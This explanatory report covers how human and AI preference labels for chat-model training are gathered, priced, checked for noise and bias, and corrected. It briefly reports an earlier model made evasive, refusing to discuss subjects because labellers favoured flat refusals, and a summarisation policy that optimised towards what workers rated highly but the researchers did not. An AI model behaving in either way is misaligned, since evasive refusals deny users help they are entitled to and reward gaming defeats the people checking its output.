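# Crowd-worker labels and AI-generated preference labels: cost, quality and inherited bias

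## What preference labels are and who makes them

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Companies that build chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude collect these labels because nobody can write down the correct answer to much of what people ask a chat model, but a reader can usually say which of two answers is better. The labels come from people paid to compare answers and from language models prompted to do the same job far more cheaply.

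A chat model starts as a base model, a network trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the training that follows into three kinds: fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Preference training mostly shapes tone, format and other qualities that are hard to write as rules. The usual procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the preference labels and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a language model does, but most of the steps are the same.

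### One comparison from start to finish

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected preference labels for InstructGPT, which it introduced shortly before ChatGPT. Customers supplied prompts through an OpenAI web page, and labellers wrote some more. For example, a prompt might ask for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. The language model in training, called the policy, writes several stories. A labeller scores each from 1 to 7, answers yes-or-no questions about it (does it follow the instruction, does it give harmful advice) and then ranks the stories from best to worst. OpenAI showed labellers between four and nine answers at a time to save labour, since a ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36.

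Other companies show two answers and ask how much better the preferred one is. In *Lecture 8* of his online course, Lambert contrasts an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on Claude, which had no midpoint and so forced a choice, with a five-point scale that allows a tie. Whatever the format, nearly everyone reduces the result to "chosen" and "rejected" before training on it.

The next step is to train a reward model, a second language model whose last layer outputs a single number in place of a word. Given the prompt and a story, it returns a score $r$. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns two scores into the probability that a labeller will choose answer A over answer B:

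$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores one point higher than B, the probability that A is preferred is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A gap of zero gives 50% and a gap of two gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave it. If A is one point ahead, the penalty is 0.31 for a label that favours A and 1.31 for a label that favours B. Training on the label for B moves the two scores closer together. It has the same effect if the labeller misread the story, because nothing in the data marks the label as a mistake.

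The last step is to train the policy. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on about 31,000 further prompts that had no human labels. The policy wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model kept the policy from being optimised towards answers that the reward model could no longer score reliably. The labellers do not see these answers during this step. The reward model transmits their judgement to the policy, along with any tendencies it has learned from their labels.

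*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model. At the optimum of the reinforcement-learning step, an answer's reward equals a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The ratio is the answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the starting model. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so the shared term cancels. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows, developers can therefore put the scaled logarithms into the formula in place of the rewards and train the policy directly on the labels.

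### People as labellers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive passages, ranked answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. The researchers had also flagged the passages and ranked the answers, and they looked for candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time, though this was a soft cut-off.

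Screening is more mechanical on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where anyone can take small online tasks for piece rates. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes a typical example. The researchers admitted only workers with at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 97%, then had three workers judge each of 600 texts. One researcher also judged 17 of the texts, and those judgments were treated as correct. The researchers passed the 56 workers who seldom disagreed strongly with the others, never differed from that researcher by more than one point, completed at least five tasks and seemed to have spent a reasonable time on the instructions.

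Tests like these catch careless workers, but they also select people who judge as the researchers do. Some of the agreement that researchers later report between themselves and their labellers therefore comes from this selection.

The people who remain form a crowd-worker pool, which workers join and leave over time. Companies often split the pool into tiers. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a group of about 30 "select" workers, roughly half from Upwork and half from MTurk with a "Masters" qualification. They regularly received the important tasks and talked with the researchers every day. A larger group of ordinary MTurk workers mainly did red-teaming (trying to provoke the model into harmful answers) on a looser schedule.

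How workers are paid affects whose preferences end up in the data. Anthropic's select group had about as many Upwork workers as MTurk workers, but the MTurk workers usually produced 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a week. They opted in to more work, and their per-task pay rewarded quick conversations. The 56-worker pool was also paid by the task, but the researchers timed the work and topped up anyone who fell below $15 an hour.

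Preference labels also depend on the instructions given to labellers. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when collecting training labels, but reversed that order for the final evaluation. A labeller following the instructions could therefore label the same pair in opposite ways at the two stages. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, warns that unclear instructions produce poor labels and can also bias the whole dataset in one direction. It also describes the usual audit, in which researchers check how consistently workers agree with one another, compare their labels with those of experts, and keep the workers who match the experts well.

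### Language models as labellers

An AI labeller, sometimes called a "judge", is a language model prompted to choose the better of two answers. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), the prompt begins with a description of the task, which can be one line or can resemble the detailed rating rules given to human workers. It may then include a few worked examples. It ends with the text, the two candidate answers and a stub such as "Preferred Response=" for the model to complete.

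The researchers take the probabilities the model assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token, so the model doesn't need to write anything. They then rescale the probabilities to add up to one. For example, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model can train on this pair of numbers, called a "soft" label, whereas a human worker would normally supply just a choice.

The order of the answers affects these models' labels, especially those from smaller models. Lee and colleagues therefore run every comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time, and average the results. If a model gives answer A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, averaging the two to 0.6 removes most of the effect of position. Swapping doesn't reduce a bias toward long answers, because the same answer is longer in either order.

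Lee and colleagues also tried asking the model to explain its reasoning before it chose, and this consistently brought its choices closer to human ones. Lambert notes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of his textbook, that developers now more commonly let the model reason in writing and state a verdict than read its token probabilities. In a variant they call direct RLAIF, Lee and colleagues dropped the labels and the reward model. The AI labeller instead rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and the rating serves as the reward.

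*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLAIF in statistical terms as replacing the probability that a person would choose A with the probability that a model would. Whether this is a good substitution depends on how closely the two probabilities match and how mismatches affect the policy.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) brought AI preference labels into the safety training of chat models. Bai and colleagues objected that human labels had made an earlier Anthropic model evasive. Crowd workers had been asked to pick the more harmless of two answers, and they often picked flat refusals to discuss a subject, since a refusal is harmless. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would turn down a harmful request and explain why. They also wanted to steer it with a short list of written principles that anyone could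 read, which is hard to do with tens of thousands of private labels.

The first stage trains on rewritten answers and involves no comparisons. It starts with a model that earlier RLHF had made helpful but not harmless. Researchers give it 182,831 prompts that invite bad behaviour. People wrote 42,496 of these, and a language model wrote the rest. If asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model complies. The researchers then instruct it to criticise its reply under one of 16 principles, and then to rewrite the reply to remove the fault. They do this four times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. Finally, they fine-tune a base model on all the rewrites, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.

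The second stage produces the preference labels. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each of the harmful prompts. A separate model, usually a base model with no chat training, is given the conversation, one principle and the answers marked (A) and (B), and its probabilities for the two letters become a soft label. One principle is to choose the less harmful answer, based on what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. Soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones, probably because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated. When the labelling model wrote out its reasoning first, it gave nearly all the probability to one answer, and the resulting policy learned to give extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got better behaviour by restricting those probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

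From there the procedure is the same as in RLHF, with a reward model trained first and the policy then trained against it. The paper's abstract accurately describes a method with no human labels for harmful outputs, but the method still relied on people. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The helpful model that wrote the criticisms had also been trained on human labels, and people wrote the principles and the worked examples in the prompts.

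### Noise, bias, agreement and accuracy

Labels can contain two kinds of error, noise and bias, which need different remedies. Noise varies from one label to the next, as when a tired worker clicks the wrong button on one pair and misreads a date on another. With enough labels, such mistakes tend to cancel out. Bias is error in the same direction every time. If a labeller favours longer answers regardless of their content, collecting more labels from that person won't remove the bias. The crowd workers who rewarded evasive answers showed bias, which seems to have come more from their instructions than from the workers themselves.

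A preference label can be wrong only if the comparison has a right answer, and some comparisons do. For example, if the prompt asks for a description of the ocean in lower-case letters only, a program can check which of two responses follows that instruction. Accuracy is then the share of labels that are correct, and the flip rate is the share that are wrong.

For many prompts no such check exists. In a lecture, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude and one by ChatGPT, and asks which is better. If 60 out of 100 readers choose the first, the other 40 are not wrong. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this 60–40 split into a score gap of about 0.4 whether the minority had different taste or had stopped paying attention, and either way the policy is then trained towards the majority's poem. For such prompts, bias can only mean a departure from the taste of some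 chosen group, and somebody has to choose the group. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of their labellers and researchers, not to human values at large.

Because right answers are scarce, researchers mostly report agreement, the share of pairs on which two labellers make the same choice. Agreement is easy to mistake for accuracy. Two labellers who always choose the longer answer agree on every pair, but both are wrong whenever the shorter one is better. Lee and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean how often the AI labeller's choice matches the human label, so it measures agreement with one particular human reference.

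Some agreement also comes free, since two people who flip coins will match on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, subtracts this share:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two labellers agree on 70% of pairs and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.20/0.50, or 0.4, meaning their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect. But if each labeller picks the first-listed answer 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of pairs by chance, and the same 70% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.06.

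In *Lecture 7* of the course, Lambert compares the two sources of labels by their noise and bias. In his rule of thumb, human data is high in noise and low in bias, so it takes work to collect and filter but gives a reliable signal in the end. Synthetic preference data, his term for AI labels, is low in noise and high in bias, so it is easier to start with but liable to cause systematic side effects in the model. Lambert calls this a colloquial rule that he heard in early debates over RLHF and RLAIF, and he recommends it for its intuitive appeal rather than on the basis of a measurement.

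Some of the cases above don't fit this rule well. Anthropic's crowd workers shared a bias towards evasive answers, and an AI labeller that changes its choice when two answers swap places is noisy. The rule therefore needs testing. If it is right, collecting more human labels on each pair should keep improving the result for some time, while collecting more labels from the same model should soon stop helping.

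## What theory predicts about worker tiers, repeated labels and shared errors

### Majority voting

The simplest remedy for noise is to ask several workers about the same pair and keep the answer that most of them choose. Suppose that each worker picks the better answer 70% of the time and that one worker's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. Three workers are all right with probability 0.343, and exactly two of them are right with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Five workers bring this to 83.7% and seven to 87.4%, with each further pair of votes adding less than the pair before. For 2N + 1 workers who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

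$$q=\sum_{i=0}^{N}\binom{2N+1}{i}\,p^{\,2N+1-i}(1-p)^{i}$$

where i counts the wrong votes.

*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) shows that the benefit of repeated labels depends heavily on p, the probability that each worker is right. If three workers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97.2% of the time, so going from three votes to eleven adds little. If workers are right 50% of the time, adding more of them doesn't help. Below 50%, voting lowers accuracy, so three workers who are each right 40% of the time have a majority that is right only 35.2% of the time.

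When workers differ in skill, their majority vote can also be less accurate than the best worker alone. If three workers are right 65%, 70% and 75% of the time, their majority is right 78.5% of the time, which is better than any of them. If they are right 55%, 70% and 85% of the time, the majority is right only 79.3% of the time, and the buyer would do better to use only the strongest worker's label.

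The problem is that every vote counts equally. A buyer who knows each worker's accuracy, p, should weight that worker's vote by log(p/(1 − p)). The weights are 0.20 for the 55% worker, 0.85 for the 70% worker and 1.73 for the 85% worker, so the 85% worker outvotes the other two combined. But the buyer first has to learn the accuracies, usually without an answer key.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

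Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to do this for patient records, where observers can disagree and nobody holds the true answer. Applied to preference labels, it runs as follows:

1. Start with a provisional answer for each pair, based on the votes. If two of three workers chose A, treat A as the better answer with probability 2/3.
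2. Score every worker against these provisional answers. This gives two rates per worker: how often they choose the first-listed answer when it is better, and how often they choose it when it is worse. A worker who habitually clicks the first answer shows up here.
3. Recompute the probability for each pair, weighting each vote by that worker's rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

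Suppose two workers with an estimated accuracy of 60% choose A and a third, at 90%, chooses B. Each vote for A contributes odds of 1.5, and these multiply to 2.25. The vote for B contributes odds of 9. Dividing 9 by 2.25 gives odds of 4 to 1 for B, or a probability of 80%, even though most of the workers chose A.

Statisticians call this back-and-forth expectation–maximisation, and Dawid and Skene describe it as a "slow but sure" way to find the most likely error rates. However, *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a survey by Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, notes that it can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so the result can depend on the starting guess.

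The survey also compares methods on three sets of labels from MTurk workers. Majority voting got 34.9% of the answers wrong on a document-retrieval task, 21.3% on a set of bird images and 10.3% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Dawid and Skene's method cut these to 30.0%, 12.0% and 7.3%.

Unlike those tasks, many preference comparisons have no right answer. The votes alone can't distinguish a pool that is right 70% of the time from a mirror-image pool that is wrong 70% of the time, so the method has to assume that workers beat chance on average. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, note that one can justify this assumption by defining the right answer as whatever most of the crowd would choose. There may be no better definition for a comparison of two poems. But under this definition, a careful worker with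 unusual taste looks the same as a careless one, so a buyer who drops workers with high estimated error rates also narrows the range of tastes in the data.

The method also needs different workers to label the same pairs. If every pair has only one label, there is nothing to compare. A worker who labels only six pairs also provides very little data.

### Another label or another pair

Money spent on a repeat vote could have bought a label on a new pair. Sheng and colleagues frame this as a choice between buying another label for an old item and buying a new item plus its label. They tested this tradeoff on 12 classification datasets by hiding the true labels, generating labels with a chosen error rate, and training decision trees on the resulting data.

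Repeated labelling improved the trained model in some settings but not in others. When labels were noisy, relabelling existing items could be better than labelling new ones, even if the new items were free. When new items cost money to prepare, labelling every item several times could give a considerable advantage, and choosing uncertain items to relabel, such as those with conflicting votes, was generally better still. In preference labelling, new items cost little when users supply the prompts and much more when specialists write them.

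Karger and colleagues asked how many labels each item needs. In their model, every worker has a fixed probability p of being right on any item, turns up once, and cannot be called back. The number of labels needed to bring the error rate down to ε then grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{q}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon},\qquad q=\mathbb{E}\left[(2p-1)^2\right]$$

Here q (not the q in the voting formula) measures the quality of the whole crowd, from 0 if everyone guesses to 1 if everyone is always right. Because of the logarithm, cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% roughly doubles the number of labels needed.

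Because of the square, a mixed crowd can need fewer labels than a uniform one with the same average accuracy. If every worker is right 75% of the time, q is 0.25. If half the workers are always right and half guess, average accuracy is still 75%, but q is 0.5 and each item needs about half as many labels. To save those labels, the buyer has to work out who is guessing by comparing workers' answers.

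Karger and colleagues found that using the first answers to decide where to send the next worker doesn't change how the cost grows, so long as workers are fleeting. It can help a great deal if the buyer can recognise good workers and bring them back. This is an argument for tiers, because the buyer pays once to find a good worker and then benefits on every later pair.

Results from such models need checking against real crowds. In the survey's comparison, an algorithm by Karger and colleagues did well on the bird images, with 11.1% of answers wrong, but got 52% wrong on document retrieval and about 40% wrong on the sentence task. Plain majority voting did much better on those last two tasks.

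### What a better worker is worth

The quantity (2p − 1)² also gives a price for skill, and one can derive it from the Bradley–Terry formula. Take a close comparison, in which the score gap r between the two answers is near zero. A careful reader chooses A with probability P, which is about 1/2 + r/4. Now suppose that a worker's label reverses the careful reader's choice at random, with flip rate e. The label names A with probability

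$$P'=(1-e)P+e(1-P)=\tfrac12+(1-2e)\left(P-\tfrac12\right)\approx\tfrac12+(1-2e)\frac{r}{4}$$

Flips shrink the signal by a factor of 1 − 2e, while the random scatter of a single label stays the same, with a variance of about 1/4. The information that one label carries about r is the squared slope of P′ divided by this variance:

$$I=\frac{\left((1-2e)/4\right)^2}{1/4}=\frac{(1-2e)^2}{4}$$

A label from a worker who is right 85% of the time is worth 0.7², or 0.49, of an error-free label. A label from a worker who is right 70% of the time is worth 0.4², or 0.16. One label from the more accurate worker is therefore worth about three from the other, so the better tier is a good buy if it costs less than about three times as much per label.

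Suppose that crowd workers are right 70% of the time and charge $0.50 a label, while experts are right 85% of the time and charge $3. (These are round numbers for illustration, not market prices.)

| Purchase | Cost | Worth in error-free labels | Worth per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert label | $3.00 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Five crowd votes on one pair, keeping the majority | $2.50 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
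| Single crowd votes on five new pairs | $2.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

The five votes on one pair are equivalent to one vote from a worker who is right 83.7% of the time, which gives 0.45. Recording the split as well raises this to about 0.51, since 5–0 is stronger evidence than 3–2. But even a thousand votes on one pair can't be worth more than one error-free label, while each new pair adds new information.

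An expert label is a worse buy here because it costs six times as much as a crowd label but is worth only three times as much. To match single crowd votes on new pairs, the expert's price would have to fall to about $1.53. At $3, the expert would have to be right 99% of the time to match them.

These results are sensitive to the crowd's accuracy, because (1 − 2e)² falls quickly near chance. If crowd workers are right 60% of the time, each label is worth only 0.04, and the $3 expert gives twice as much value per dollar. If preparing a pair costs more than about $0.59, five votes on one pair give more for the money than single votes on five pairs.

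The weakest assumption is that a worker is equally accurate on every pair. Suppose crowd workers are right 90% of the time on easy pairs and 50% on hard ones, and half the pairs are hard. Their average accuracy is 70%, but a majority of five votes is right 99.1% of the time on the easy pairs and still only 50% on the hard ones. Overall accuracy is then 74.6%, well short of the 83.7% predicted if workers were 70% accurate on every pair. On the hard pairs, one expert who is right 80% of the time is more accurate than any number of these crowd workers. Ibrahim and colleagues describe extensions of Dawid and Skene's method that estimate each item's difficulty as well as each worker's skill, but these extensions have to estimate more quantities from the same votes.

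Flips also shrink the score gaps that a reward model learns. If careful readers would split 80–20 on a pair, workers who are right 70% of the time split 62–38, and the learned score gap falls from 1.39 to 0.49. When the whole dataset has the same flip rate, the better answer still gets the higher score. But if crowd workers label poems and experts label proofs, the reward model learns gaps on two different scales.

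The choice of pairs can matter as much as the choice of workers. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated labelling for 100 items with hidden quality scores. They approximated the information in a comparison as p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first item wins, so close pairs are the most informative. A tournament that favoured close pairs needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. The usual method, random pairs with a Bradley–Terry model, needed more than 17,500 to overtake it. However, the simulation had no careless or unskilled workers, and real workers are likely to make the most mistakes on close pairs.

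### Errors that labellers share

The calculations so far need mistakes to be independent. If the errors of any two workers on the same pair have correlation c, then n votes do the work of only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}$$

independent votes. Five votes with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5. A hundred count as 1.66, and no number of votes gets past 1/0.6, or 1.67. Errors become correlated when workers follow the same misleading instructions, use the same shortcut or, as some crowd workers do, consult the same chatbot.

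If three out of five workers copy their labels from the same chatbot, they always form the majority. If the chatbot is right 75% of the time, so is the vote, however good the other two workers are. Dawid and Skene's method makes the problem worse. Because the copiers always agree, it rates them as highly accurate and the independent workers as error-prone.

To correct for shared errors, Ibrahim and colleagues sort workers into groups by how closely their answers correlate, combine the votes within each group, and then treat each group as one voter. In a synthetic test with 80 workers in four groups, this improved both majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method. By the same logic, five labels from one AI labeller should count as one vote.

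The number of human labels needed to match a biased AI labeller depends on the size of the bias. Suppose a developer wants to estimate a new policy's win rate, the share of prompts on which people prefer its answer to a rival's. The true rate is 50%, but the AI labeller's choices average 55%. Even with a million AI labels, the estimate will be about 5 points too high. An estimate from n unbiased human labels has a typical error of √(0.25/n), which is also 5 points when n is 100. So 100 human labels are about as accurate as even an unlimited number of labels from this AI labeller, and 400 human labels, with a typical error of 2.5 points, are more accurate. Matching an AI labeller with a bias of 2 points would take 625 human labels, and matching one with a bias of 1 point would take 2,500.

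This quantifies Lambert's rule of thumb about noisy human labels and biased model labels. It holds only if the human labels are unbiased. A crowd that shares a preference for evasive answers faces the same kind of limit.

An AI labeller that overrated every model by 5 points would still rank them correctly, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the bias can vary with the model under test and even reverse a ranking. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right wherever the labeller is right. Any extra question that a better model gets right is then one the labeller gets wrong, so the labeller marks the correct answer as an error and ranks the best model last.

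Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, but they do show the effect. Llama 3 70B correctly answers 79% of the questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. When Dorner and colleagues used its answers as the key for ten leading models, the ranking changed substantially. Even if a judge agrees with the truth on 85% of items, its estimate of a model's accuracy could be off by 15 points in either direction, so without further assumptions it can only be trusted to rank models more than 30 points apart.

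### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

Developers can estimate an AI labeller's bias by having people label a small random sample of the same material. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this into a general method, building on older techniques from survey sampling. For a win rate, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\tilde s_j-s_j)$$

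where s̃ is the AI label (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and s is the human one. The first term is the AI labeller's average over a large set. The second is its average error on the small set that people also labelled.

For example, suppose the AI labeller gives the new policy a win rate of 58% over 10,000 comparisons, and experts label another 400. On those 400, the win rate is 57% by the AI labeller's labels and 52% by the experts', so the AI labeller overestimates by 5 points and the corrected estimate is 53%. If the two disagree on a fifth of the 400 pairs, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 2.3 points. It would be 2.5 points with the 400 expert labels alone, so adding the 10,000 AI labels reduces the standard error about as much as adding 80 expert labels would.

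When AI labels correlate only weakly with the human ones, the correction adds noise and can make the estimate worse than one based on the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by taking a weighted average of the corrected and human-only estimates, with the weights chosen from the data. In the example, the best weight on the corrected estimate is about 58%, and the AI labels then improve the estimate as much as about 210 extra expert labels would.

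Dorner and colleagues worked out how far any such method can go. If the AI and human labels have correlation ρ, no unbiased method using randomly sampled items can multiply the value of the human labels by more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

In the example ρ is 0.6, so even with unlimited AI labels the 400 expert labels could do the work of only about 625.

Their main result covers a judge that agrees with the truth at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the model it is judging gets answers right. Then ρ² can't exceed one half, and the judge at best doubles the value of the human labels. For example, suppose a model gets 90% of questions right and a judge marks 90% of its answers correctly. If the judge catches every failure and all its mistakes are false alarms, it flags 20% of the answers, and only half of those are real failures. This gives a ρ² of 0.44 and a multiplier of 1.8.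 A judge that approved every answer would also be right 90% of the time but would contribute nothing.

Head-to-head win rates often don't meet this condition, because a win rate near 50% is lower than a decent judge's rate of agreement with people. The correlation formula still applies, and for two evenly matched policies and an unbiased judge, ρ² equals (1 − 2e)². This is the same quantity as in the tier price rule, except that e is now the judge's rate of disagreement with people. A judge with 85% agreement can multiply the value of human labels by at most 1.96, and one with 90% agreement by at most 2.8.

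Dorner and colleagues' measurements fit these limits. With GPT-4 as judge on MT-Bench, a set of chat prompts with expert comparisons, the multiplier stayed below two for all six models, though it came close for some. On MMLU it exceeded two only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of just its choices helped somewhat. The multiplier then slightly exceeded two when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B, but not when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

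These judges date from 2024, and a better one could save more. At 95% agreement the formula allows a multiplier of 5.3, but no judge can reach that level if the human labels it must match are noisy. The main bound also loosens when judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can raise the multiplier to four. The same mathematics applies to a crowd judged against experts. If the crowd's majority is less accurate than the model under test, crowd labels can at most double the value of the expert labels.

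*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. In a simple version, suppose a judge recognises 85% of true wins and wrongly reports 25% of losses as wins. A reported win rate of 58% then implies a true rate of (0.58 − 0.25)/(0.85 − 0.25), or 55%. The paper also lets these error rates differ between kinds of output.

Correcting a win rate doesn't identify which of the 10,000 AI labels were wrong, so a reward model trained on them still learns from the wrong ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method from averages to problems such as logistic regression, where the training penalty has a single lowest value. That would include a Bradley–Terry model built on fixed features, but their proof doesn't cover training a whole neural network.

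### Paying for agreement

Workers' error rates also depend on effort, which a buyer can try to influence through pay, but raising pay may not be enough. Karger and colleagues cite experiments by Mason and Watts in which higher pay brought faster responses but not better ones. Paying only for correct answers is difficult when nobody knows them, and withholding payment annoys workers and makes them harder to recruit again. Most buyers therefore pay for every answer.

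An alternative is to pay workers when they agree with each other. Two diligent workers who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of pairs (both right on 49%, both wrong on 9%), so at $0.50 per match they earn an average of $0.29 a pair. Workers who always click the first answer, or who all copy the same chatbot, match each other every time and earn the full $0.50 without reading anything. Once most of the pool does this, anyone who judges the answers independently earns less.

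Peer-prediction payments are designed to remove this reward. They still compare workers with one another, but pay only for agreement beyond what would occur if nobody read the answers. In one version, two workers label one pair in common and other pairs separately. Each earns a bonus if their answers to the shared pair match and loses the same amount if their answers to two different pairs match. Workers who always click the first answer match both times and earn nothing. If the answers appear in random order, two diligent workers who are each right 70% of the time match on 58% of shared pairs and 50% of different ones, a margin of 8 points. For two workers who are each right 85% of the time, the margin is 24.5 points, about three times as large. If each worker's error rate is e, the margin is (1 − 2e)²/2, so pay rises in line with the information in the labels.

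This scheme still rewards workers for copying a chatbot, because nobody can detect a shared shortcut from the workers' answers alone. Workers who paste every pair into the same chatbot match on all shared pairs and on about half of the different ones. Their margin is 50 points, the same as for two perfect workers. Workers who always choose the longer answer earn just as much and spend almost no time.

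The buyer therefore needs an outside check, such as mixing in pairs with known answers or having trusted experts relabel a sample. Twenty such checks are too few to reliably distinguish a worker who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 85% of the time, because the first worker's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 10 points.

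## How well human labellers agree, and whether expert tiers do better

The price rule for tiers requires knowing each worker's accuracy, but for most preference labels researchers can measure only agreement. Two people comparing the same pair of summaries or chat answers usually agree 60–80% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed. Screening, training and credentials raise this figure less than a buyer might hope.

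### OpenAI's early studies

Early agreement was poor. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), freelancers supplied by Scale AI picked the best of several texts, and their choice matched the researchers' 44% of the time on a sentiment task and 38% on summaries of Reddit posts. Guessing would score well under 50%, since there were more than two options. Scale AI mixed in test items that looked like real ones and tracked each worker's score on them, so carelessness was probably not the main problem. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, explain that these workers liked summaries that copied text from the original. The trained model therefore produced summaries that the workers rated highly but the researchers didn't.

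Stiennon and colleagues kept the Reddit task but managed the labellers much more closely. They hired people through Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge and paid them by the hour. During paid training, labellers were sometimes immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept labellers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. They also answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers as the project went on. Before reading a post, labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

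The study collected 64,832 comparisons. Most pairs got only one label, but 10–20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool so that the researchers could measure agreement. Two labellers made the same choice 72% of the time. On a subset that the researchers also labelled, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points). The researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points), about as often as the labellers did.

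There is no sign that the screening test for InstructGPT raised agreement either. Ouyang and colleagues report that their screened labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a second group, hired from the same vendors without screening, agreed 77.3% of the time. This doesn't prove that screening does harm, because the test also looked for sensitivity to offensive content and the two groups may have compared different pairs.

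Like the screened group, the unscreened group preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's by a wide margin. The researchers also divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labellers in their training data and 69.6% of those made by the fifth group, so most of what they learned carried over to new labellers, at least those from the same vendors. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

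*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic chose workers by reading candidates' conversations with the model and picking people whose dialogues were varied and sophisticated. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. This method avoids choosing workers because they share the researchers' opinions, but it doesn't test their judgement directly.

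### Later datasets

*HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, used stricter entry rules. It recruited native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree and an approval rating above 99% on Prolific, a platform that supplies research participants. Candidates then had to label at least nine out of ten easy pairs correctly, which someone guessing would do about 1% of the time. The researchers tested 50 people and kept 16. Even so, agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. A test on easy pairs can show that a worker is paying attention, but it is weak evidence of how they will judge two good answers.

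Most public datasets include only one combined label per pair of answers, which hides disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two of them. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, about 1,000 US-based crowd workers scored the answers in 12,000 pairs, with three to five people on each pair. For MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, 189 people recruited through Prolific compared about 10,000 pairs, with four people on each.

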